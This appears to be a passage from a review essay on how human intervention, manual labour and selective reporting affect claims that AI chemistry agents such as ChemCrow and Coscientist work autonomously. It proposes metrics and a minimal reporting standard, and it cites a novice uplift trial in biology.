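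Laboratories do not always need a higher level of autonomy. Hung, Yager and colleagues report cases in which researchers preferred partial automation to a full self-driving laboratory. They had developed an earlier scale from a survey with 102 responses.

### Counting gates and completed loops

Li and colleagues suggest reporting two rates alongside the level:

- human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential decisions
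- loop-completion rate = runs that complete the loop with no mandatory gate ÷ all runs

A mandatory gate is a human intervention without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue, such as required approval before a robot starts. Watching the run, being able to stop it in an emergency, setting the initial limits and inspecting the results afterwards are not gates if the agent could have continued without them.

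The loop-completion rate is the share of repeated runs in which a system completes the physical loop without a gate. A system that does so in eight of ten runs has a rate of 0.8. Li and colleagues define a system's overall level as the highest one it reaches in at least a chosen share of its runs, but they do not specify that share. If the eight runs reach L3 and the other two reach L2, the system is at L3 with a threshold of 80% and at L2 with a threshold of 90%.

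Nobody can calculate this rate for the Coscientist couplings without knowing the number of attempts. AutoLabs' rate for the physical loop is 0 in normal use, even if every procedure it writes is perfect, because each run has to wait for a person.

### The human-intervention rate for ChemCrow and Coscientist

The human-intervention rate looks more precise than a level, but it depends heavily on what counts as a decision. ChemCrow's synthesis of the insect repellent DEET and Coscientist's Suzuki coupling are useful test cases. The published accounts leave gaps, so the calculation needs several assumptions:

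- The count starts with the user's request and ends when the robot finishes.
- ChemCrow's user gave permission once, and the agent asked for no other help.
- Nobody at IBM had to approve ChemCrow's plan separately.
- ChemCrow's software revised the DEET procedure at least once before the robot accepted it.
- Nobody had to approve Coscientist's protocol or choose between several of its plans.
- The heater-shaker correction was part of the Suzuki coupling.
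- Choices made by IBM's planning models count as machine decisions.

Suppose first that each kind of choice counts as one decision. ChemCrow's synthesis then involved five decisions: the compound, the reactants, the amounts and conditions, the revision of the procedure, and the launch. Only the launch needed permission, so the rate is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20. Coscientist's coupling involved four: the reagents, the amounts and conditions, the code correction, and the launch. None needed permission, so the rate is 0 ÷ 4 = 0.

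If each reagent, amount and condition counts as a separate decision, DEET's two reactants, two amounts, solvent, temperature and time make seven decisions instead of two, which brings its total to ten. Its rate falls to 0.10, although the user did the same thing. Coscientist's four reagents, four amounts, temperature and time raise its total to 12, but its rate stays at 0.

The measured autonomy also depends on where an experiment is taken to end. Li and colleagues do not count inspection after a run if the agent could proceed without it. But neither system had shown that it could identify these products, so an experiment that ends with a checked product needed a person's judgement. Counting that judgement adds one decision and one gate to each experiment.

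The final calculation is the share of decisions that needed a person when three human choices made during setup also count: the goal, the stock solutions and the method of analysis. It assumes that people made all three choices in both experiments, and it departs from Li and colleagues' definition, which excludes initial limits.

| What counts as a decision | ChemCrow, DEET | Coscientist, Suzuki coupling |
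|---|---|---|
| Each kind of choice, from request to end of robot run | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |
| Each reagent, amount and condition separately | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10 | 0 ÷ 12 = 0 |
| Each kind of choice, plus identifying the product | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 |
| The same, plus three setup choices | 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 |

Coscientist's rate therefore ranges from 0 to 0.50 for a single experiment. The rate also depends on assumptions, so a published rate is of little use without a list of the decisions behind it. For example, if a chemist had to pick one of several plans before the robot could start, the 0 in the first row would become 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20.

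### What the rate leaves out

Coscientist's rate can be zero even though people filled the source plate and carried plates during the experiment, because the formula counts only decisions, not manual steps.

A separate count of physical steps would correct this. Four steps in the Coscientist couplings are clear enough to count: people filled the source plate, the robot dosed the liquids, people moved the plates, and the heater-shaker heated and mixed the liquids. People did two of the four, or 50%. This figure also depends on how finely one divides the work, but it shows that the experiment involved manual labour.

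Decisions and physical work can also fail separately. *Labference* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated robot arm had to bring the reading on a scale up to a target by adding one of four standard weights. A controller based on a GPT model chose the correct weight in all ten trials but completed the task in only eight. The two failures involved weights that slipped or fell. The controller would get a perfect score if only its choices were counted. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, it would complete a procedure with five such steps about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

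Two other models, trained to turn images and instructions directly into movements, had the opposite problem. They chose the correct weight in 20% and 18% of 50 trials each, below the 25% expected from random choice. In some failed trials, they moved the wrong weight competently.

The human-intervention rate also counts all gates equally and excludes optional help. A user who clicks "yes" without reading the plan adds one gate, as does a chemist who spends a day checking it. In the Google campaign, the chemists' diagnosis of the incompatible ingredients might not count, because the software could have continued testing without it.

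Developers could lower the rate without improving the agent. For example, removing ChemCrow's permission step would cut its rate from 0.20 to 0 but also remove a safeguard. Liu and colleagues argue that a laboratory is autonomous only if its agent can be trusted with the hardware unsupervised and can recognize when to defer to a person. By that standard, an agent that stops to ask about a doubtful plan may be better than one that never asks, so it would help to report which requests were justified.

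### How long a system runs with and without help

Volk and Abolhasani propose measuring a laboratory's operating lifetime, which is how long it can keep doing experiments. They ask for demonstrated and theoretical lifetimes, each reported both assisted and unassisted. The demonstrated lifetime is how long the laboratory actually ran, preferably given as an average over several runs as well as the longest run. The theoretical lifetime is how long it could run without limits such as the volume of chemicals supplied.

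In their own example, a droplet reactor could run for a month without stopping or being cleaned, but one ingredient went bad within two days, so someone had to make a fresh batch every two days. The demonstrated unassisted lifetime was therefore two days, and the demonstrated assisted lifetime was up to a month. In a 30-day month, a person would have to make 14 more batches after the first. Reporting only the month-long run would give a very misleading idea of the labour involved.

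The Liverpool run had a demonstrated assisted lifetime of at least eight days, but Burger and colleagues do not give an unassisted one. Full supply stations held enough vials for about a week, but faults occurred about every two days, so an unassisted run would probably end well before the vials ran out unless the system could recover from faults by itself.

Lifetimes are harder to manipulate than the human-intervention rate, because they do not depend on what counts as a decision. However, they do not measure how much work the assistance took. Fourteen fresh batches could take a few hours in total to prepare, or a large part of the month. An unassisted lifetime also does not measure whether the results were right, so a laboratory could run for weeks and misidentify its products throughout.

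### Rating what the robot can do

Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, rate the robot's abilities instead of the work people do. The name stands for adaptability and learning, dexterity, perception, and task complexity:

- **Adaptability and learning** covers whether the robot can handle new materials or adjust during a task. One robot learned in simulation to weigh powders that flow differently, then weighed unfamiliar amounts to within milligrams.
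- **Dexterity** covers how well it handles objects, including the number of joints in its arm, its grippers and its sense of force.
- **Perception** covers what it can detect, such as transparent glassware, which cameras often find difficult.
- **Task complexity** covers how long and varied a procedure it can manage. In one example, several robots carried out a 12-step workflow for X-ray diffraction.

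Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia conclude that most robots that link laboratory instruments still follow structured routines, with little perception, adaptation or error handling. Their examples include a platform for inorganic synthesis, evidently A-Lab, whose robots they say lack flexibility in individual tasks. A-Lab can still have a high autonomy level, because its software made the scientific choices while its robots repeated prepared movements.

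ADePT is useful for predicting which faults a robot might handle without a person, but it is not a substitute for measuring human work. RoboChem, a system that optimises light-driven reactions, has no robot arm and moves liquids through fixed equipment. It would presumably score low on dexterity, yet it could need less human help than a dexterous robot that often drops vials.

### A minimal report

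Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rise of the Robochemist*, point out that people's small adjustments and setup decisions often go unrecorded even in automated laboratories, which can matter for reproducing the work. Of these proposals, Li and colleagues' comes closest to a remedy. They recommend recording the agent's permitted tools, approval gates and stopping conditions, along with its inputs, outputs, software versions and any human overrides. They also want evaluations to count human interventions, recoveries, and blocked or unsafe actions. Their main concern is safety, so the list does not include who made the solutions or carried the plates.

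A minimal report on human work needs five items. Each would have settled a question that the published accounts of earlier experiments leave open:

| Item | What to record | Question it would have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Solutions, equipment, code and instructions in place when the run began | Did IBM's staff prepare ChemCrow's solutions before or after seeing its plan? |
| Supplied menu | Every reagent, instrument and command available to the agent, including unused ones | How many reagent combinations could Coscientist choose from? |
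| Interventions | Time, reason, minutes of work, and whether the run could have continued without help | Did someone type the advice in Coscientist's colour task during the run? |
| Discarded runs | Every rejected plan and abandoned run, with the reason | Did the robot run Coscientist's first plan, or one that a chemist picked? |
| Judge of the result | Who or what identified the product, how, and whether this affected the next experiment | Did manual X-ray analysis influence A-Lab's choice of recipes? |

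An entry in the intervention log could be as short as this invented example: "Day 3, 02:10: gripper dropped vial 212; operator restarted the system from home; 6 minutes of work; run could not continue without help." It should also be clear which program made each decision. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* warns that a result should be attributed to the whole system unless separate tests show which component produced it. For ChemCrow, this means distinguishing GPT-4's choices from those of IBM's planning models.

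A list of events is more useful than a ready-made rate because readers who disagree about what counts as a consequential decision could each calculate their own rate from it. They could also calculate the assisted and unassisted lifetimes and add up the minutes of human work, a total that none of the level scales requires.

Some of this record could be kept automatically. When people repaired faults by remote control in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the software saved video from the arm's camera and logged the arm's position 20 times a second. Repairs by hand aren't recorded this way, so someone has to write them down. That should not take long. At Liverpool's later fault rate, an eight-day run would have three or four faults, and the log would probably fit on one page even with the refills included.

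## What a claim of autonomy implies about unassisted work

Most people learn about these experiments from press releases, news articles and surveys, not from the papers. These accounts often change the papers' wording and tend to leave out the human work.

### From the papers to the press

In Nature, Boiko and colleagues acknowledged that people moved the plates and called Coscientist "(semi-)autonomous" in the abstract. The Carnegie Mellon press release, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023), omits both points. Duffy writes that a non-organic intelligent system had "for the first time designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment". Later in the release, Duffy writes that a human working with the system can run experiments faster than a human alone, which fits the evidence much better.

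The words "for the first time" are also doubtful. Liverpool's mobile robot had chosen and run 688 experiments three years earlier. Coscientist was first only if designing an experiment includes working out the procedure from a plain-English request, which the Liverpool optimiser did not do. Duffy also calls the work fully traceable and reproducible because the system documents each step, but the researchers had not released the full code and prompts.

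In Chemistry World's *First GPT-4-powered AI lab assistant independently directs key organic reactions*, Gabe Gomes, who led the project, said that Coscientist executes experiments "and analyses results". That is true of the colour task, but Boiko identified the products of the two couplings. The Decoder included the researchers' caveat, reporting that the experiment required human intervention only to change the plates, but this omits the human work on the stock solutions and the chemical analysis.

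The most informative popular account is Stoughton's, written for the National Science Foundation. Stoughton opens with the claim that the AI "nailed it on the first try", but later mentions that the team provided the chemicals, gave a hint in the colour task and analysed the samples.

### An optimisation that never reached the laboratory

Several surveys contain a more serious error. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) states that Coscientist autonomously optimised Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions. *Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) credits it with designing and optimising a palladium-catalysed coupling. The strongest claim is in Scripps AI Enablement's undated directory entry, *Coscientist (CMU)*, which rates the system "fully autonomous" and describes reaction optimisations carried out "with no human intervention on the experimental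 loop".

These descriptions merge two separate experiments. The robot ran the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings without any reported search for better conditions, and the optimisation used only stored yields. Merging them gives the false impression of a closed loop in which the agent improved a physical reaction through repeated experiments.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* is otherwise careful about autonomy, but this review lists closed-loop reaction optimisation as physical evidence for Coscientist. The Nature abstract probably contributed to the confusion, because it mentions the successful optimisation of palladium-catalysed couplings without adding that the yields came from existing data. The press release was more accurate on this point than the surveys, since Duffy wrote that Coscientist solved optimisation problems "by analyzing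 previously collected data".

*A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) defines autonomous discovery as research without direct human intervention. It names Coscientist as a milestone for designing, running and analysing experiments in a cloud laboratory. Coscientist's run at Emerald Cloud Lab consisted of a single caffeine measurement, in which the agent made few decisions.

Not every survey exaggerates. Ramos and colleagues, for example, wrote of "semi-autonomous robots" and "minimal human intervention". *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* states that human researchers made and tested 92 small proteins designed by another AI system, yet it describes ChemCrow as having "autonomously synthesized" its products. The most likely explanation is that surveys follow the abstract of each paper they cover. If so, people who read surveys will seldom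 see a caveat that appears only in the methods section.

### Official risk assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a government-backed review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that self-driving laboratories can complete cycles of design and testing "without human intervention". The same paragraph adds that full automation is still a challenge, partly because machines fail.

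One of its examples shows how both statements can be true. A laboratory completed 20 rounds of design improvement in two months, but the work amounted to only one or two weeks of uninterrupted production. The machines may have needed no help within a round, but something held up the work for most of the two months.

The October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says more explicitly that the automation is partial and that humans "remain essential for oversight and implementation".

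The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, states that AI agents can now operate laboratory equipment. It cites the ChemCrow paper as an example of adding a chat interface to chemistry software, and says such interfaces let inexpert users operate sophisticated tools. ChemCrow is good evidence that the interface works, but weaker evidence about inexpert users, because Bran and colleagues had expert chemists grade its answers and did not measure what beginners could do with it. The report acknowledges more generally that there is little research on how much more accessible such interfaces make the tools.

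These official reports are therefore more cautious than many of the surveys. A reader who sees only the phrase "without human intervention" could still conclude that an AI can do chemistry alone.

### Four claims that "autonomous" can make

People use "autonomous" to make claims of very different strength. The table lists four of these claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence so far |
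|---|---|---|
| The agent made the choices in this run | Nobody supplied the answers or picked among its plans, and it had real alternatives | Fairly good for Coscientist's reagents and amounts; mixed for the other systems |
| With a prepared robot, the agent reliably makes the product | Many complete runs, with every failure counted and the products confirmed | No success rate based on more than a few complete runs |
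| The agent could do this in an ordinary laboratory without a chemist | An untrained person or a general-purpose robot could do the remaining work from the agent's instructions | No direct test in chemistry; indirect evidence from biology |
| The agent could also do this with unfamiliar chemistry | It can plan without a known recipe, and can recognise and explain unexpected results | Good for planning with human guidance; weak for explaining failures |

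The claim that the agent made the choices is about one event, so a single complete record could prove it. The published accounts of the Coscientist couplings don't prove it, but they make it believable. For ChemCrow, the claim is true only if "the agent" includes IBM's planning models, which chose the reactants.

One success cannot establish that a system is reliable, because reliability depends on how often it succeeds. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* ranks evidence on six levels, from an answer that only sounds plausible to independent replication. A successful experiment reaches the fifth level, and the sixth requires reproducing the result with other operators, equipment or laboratories. According to the review, such replication would probably change which systems look best, because a system may depend on the laboratory that built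 it.

A large number of reactions does not by itself show how well a model works unassisted. The TEMPO campaign included 10,080 reactions, which is a lot of evidence about the robot's dosing. But the laboratory tested only four of the model's proposals, and experiments supported three. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Chemists had also picked those four, so the rate would not describe the model's proposals without their selection.

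An agent working in an ordinary laboratory without a chemist would have to do all the setup itself, including choosing suitable reagents, dissolving them and connecting the instruments to its software. The Coscientist team was trying to solve a narrower problem. Gomes told Scientific American that the idea came from a worry that chemists and biologists would not use the university's planned cloud laboratory, because they would have to control it through code. The experiments support this aim well, since the agent wrote working code from a plain request.

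Gomes also told Stoughton, more broadly, that such systems can "significantly decrease the entry barrier for basically any field". The example was a biologist with no training in Suzuki reactions who asks Coscientist to help plan one. Coscientist could realistically help with the planning, but the biologist already knows how to work in a laboratory. Someone without that experience would face a much higher barrier.

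An autonomous system has to do more when the chemistry is unfamiliar. Coscientist and ChemCrow ran reactions too familiar to show much about how they would handle this. The models in the 2026 campaigns did propose new chemistry, but in the one-pot campaign chemists had to find out why the first round had failed.

Experiments have shown that models can help plan new chemistry for a well-equipped robotic laboratory with experts on hand, but not that they can get even a textbook reaction done in an ordinary laboratory with no chemist available.

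### Manual work that needs no expertise

A defender of the stronger claims could object that carrying a plate takes no knowledge of chemistry, so it should not matter that a person did it if a conveyor belt could have. The objection is good when the claim is only that the agent made the choices. Emerald's operators, who do the manual work but make very few scientific decisions, also support it.

Some manual work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. For example, if a little solid stays undissolved in a stock solution, the solution is weaker than labelled, and every well that receives it gets too little of the compound. An experienced chemist may notice the haze and warm the vial, while a beginner may miss the problem.

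Failed transfers can be just as hard to notice. In the oxidant screen by Liu and colleagues, two probable failures went unnoticed until the agent read the measurements. Purification takes even more skill. The person who purified ChemCrow's chromophore on a silica column had to decide which portions of liquid contained the product.

A practical test is whether someone with no chemistry training could do the step correctly from the agent's own instructions. Such a person could easily carry a plate but probably couldn't run a column without practice. The instructions must come from the agent. Emerald's operators follow instructions from the company's software, so their success does not show that a language model could direct untrained staff.

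An agent's planning is no less good because a skilled person helped carry out the experiment. Many professors design excellent experiments that they could no longer carry out themselves, and they are still respected as chemists. But their plans aren't enough without students to do the lab work, and the same is true of an agent's plans.

### Novices with AI help in a biology laboratory

The best available test of this question comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston.

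The researchers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet only. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no training in the laboratory work. They received goals without procedures and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

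The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA:

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

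The difference in the main measure could easily be due to chance. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. The AI group completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

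For a claim about working without an expert, the low success rate matters more than the comparison between the groups. About 95% of the people with AI help did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the researchers had already bought the materials, set up the laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

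Tacit skill explains only part of the difficulty. Measuring small volumes accurately was an obstacle at first, and so few people met the 5% accuracy standard that on the second day the researchers let those within 10% move on to other tasks. But growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it relies on practised technique, went better than they predicted, even without AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does.

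Assembling DNA went badly partly because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better manual skill would not have fixed these errors, although an expert might have noticed them.

Computer-based tests give much more favourable results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a question-and-answer test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The novices in the trial could also use o3, but a novice first has to notice a problem and describe it, whereas experts had written the test questions in technical language.

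The trial is only indirect evidence about chemistry agents. It measured how much AI helps beginners, who may ignore or misunderstand its advice. An agent that controls a robot avoids some of those problems, but for work that a robot cannot do, an agent without a chemist would have to rely on someone much like these participants. A similar trial could test the claim directly by giving beginners and trained chemists the same agent and comparing how well they carry out simple, safe syntheses.

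### Runs that nobody reports

Most of the evidence for autonomy comes from runs that researchers chose to publish. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A system that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A paper that describes only a success would look the same as one about a system that always works.

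Selection can also happen without anyone deciding to hide failures. Suppose 20 groups each try such a system once and four succeed. If only those four publish, readers of a survey of published papers will see agents that seem to work every time.

Stoughton's phrase "nailed it on the first try" can't be taken as a count of attempts, because the same article mentions that the first version of the code failed. The phrase may mean that the first protocol to finish gave both products, which would still be impressive, but the main text of the paper doesn't confirm this.

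Some accounts report failures, which makes their successes easier to believe. Google and Molecule.one disclosed that their first round of experiments failed. Szymanski and colleagues listed all of A-Lab's targets, including those it did not make. OpenAI reported that experiments disproved one of GPT-5.4's four proposals.

OpenAI was less precise about the manual checks of the TEMPO result. It wrote that chemists "repeated representative reactions at bench scale", but most of the 14 pairings were not repeats because they used new boronic acids. The first four were also not representative, since the chemists had picked them for their relatively high yields.

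*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* recommends reporting the number and nature of failed procedures, recovery attempts and human interventions. Simulations can provide some of the missing repetitions. *ChemWorld* lets researchers replay an agent's simulated chemistry experiment under the same conditions. They can use these replays to measure how often the planning works, but a simulation includes only the physical faults that its builders thought to add.

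### What human involvement does not prove

The opposite mistake is to assume that an AI would have failed whenever a person took part. People may have been there for other reasons:

- **Caution.** ChemCrow's software could launch a synthesis by itself, but its developers made it ask for permission first.
- **Cost.** A laboratory that runs one plate a week has little reason to buy a robot to carry it.
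- **Hardware.** An OT-2 cannot weigh powders, no matter which language model controls it.
- **The purpose of the test.** Chemists repeated part of the TEMPO work by hand partly to find out whether the effect would hold outside the robotic laboratory. Using the same robots again would have been a weaker check.

To find out whether human help was necessary, researchers have to remove it or record what would have happened without it. For example, a chemist could review each plan and record whether they would have stopped it, without being able to change it, while the robot runs every plan that is safe. If the chemist would have stopped none of 50 plans, the true rate at which this chemist would stop plans is probably below 6% (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the chemist would have stopped ten, the results of those ten would show whether the objections were right.

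Researchers can test the effect of supplied information in the same way. In their supplementary information, Yeow and colleagues list tests with and without the files they attached for the language model. A similar test of Coscientist's colour task would have shown how often the agent succeeded without the hint.

The Coscientist and ChemCrow experiments used GPT-4 in 2023, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since. If GPT-4 could plan a Suzuki coupling from a stocked plate, a current model almost certainly can, but GPT-4's failures are poor evidence of what current models would get wrong. The novice trial has the same limitation, because most of its models dated from mid-2025 and people may have become better at using models since then.

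Newer studies have begun to fill this gap for planning. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, compared five reasoning models on two benchmark problems, one based on a hydrogen-producing experiment with ten adjustable quantities. None of the five models existed when the Coscientist paper appeared. Such benchmarks are fairly easy to keep up to date, but they measure only how well a model chooses experiments.

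Better models alone will not remove all the human work, because someone or something still has to dissolve the reagents and clear a blocked needle, and progress on those tasks depends heavily on robots. A stronger model could reduce the need for expertise sooner than it reduces the need for labour. For example, it could recognise from a photograph that a solid has not dissolved and tell an untrained helper what to do. In the novice trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, so the trial was a limited test of that kind of help, even for 2025 models.
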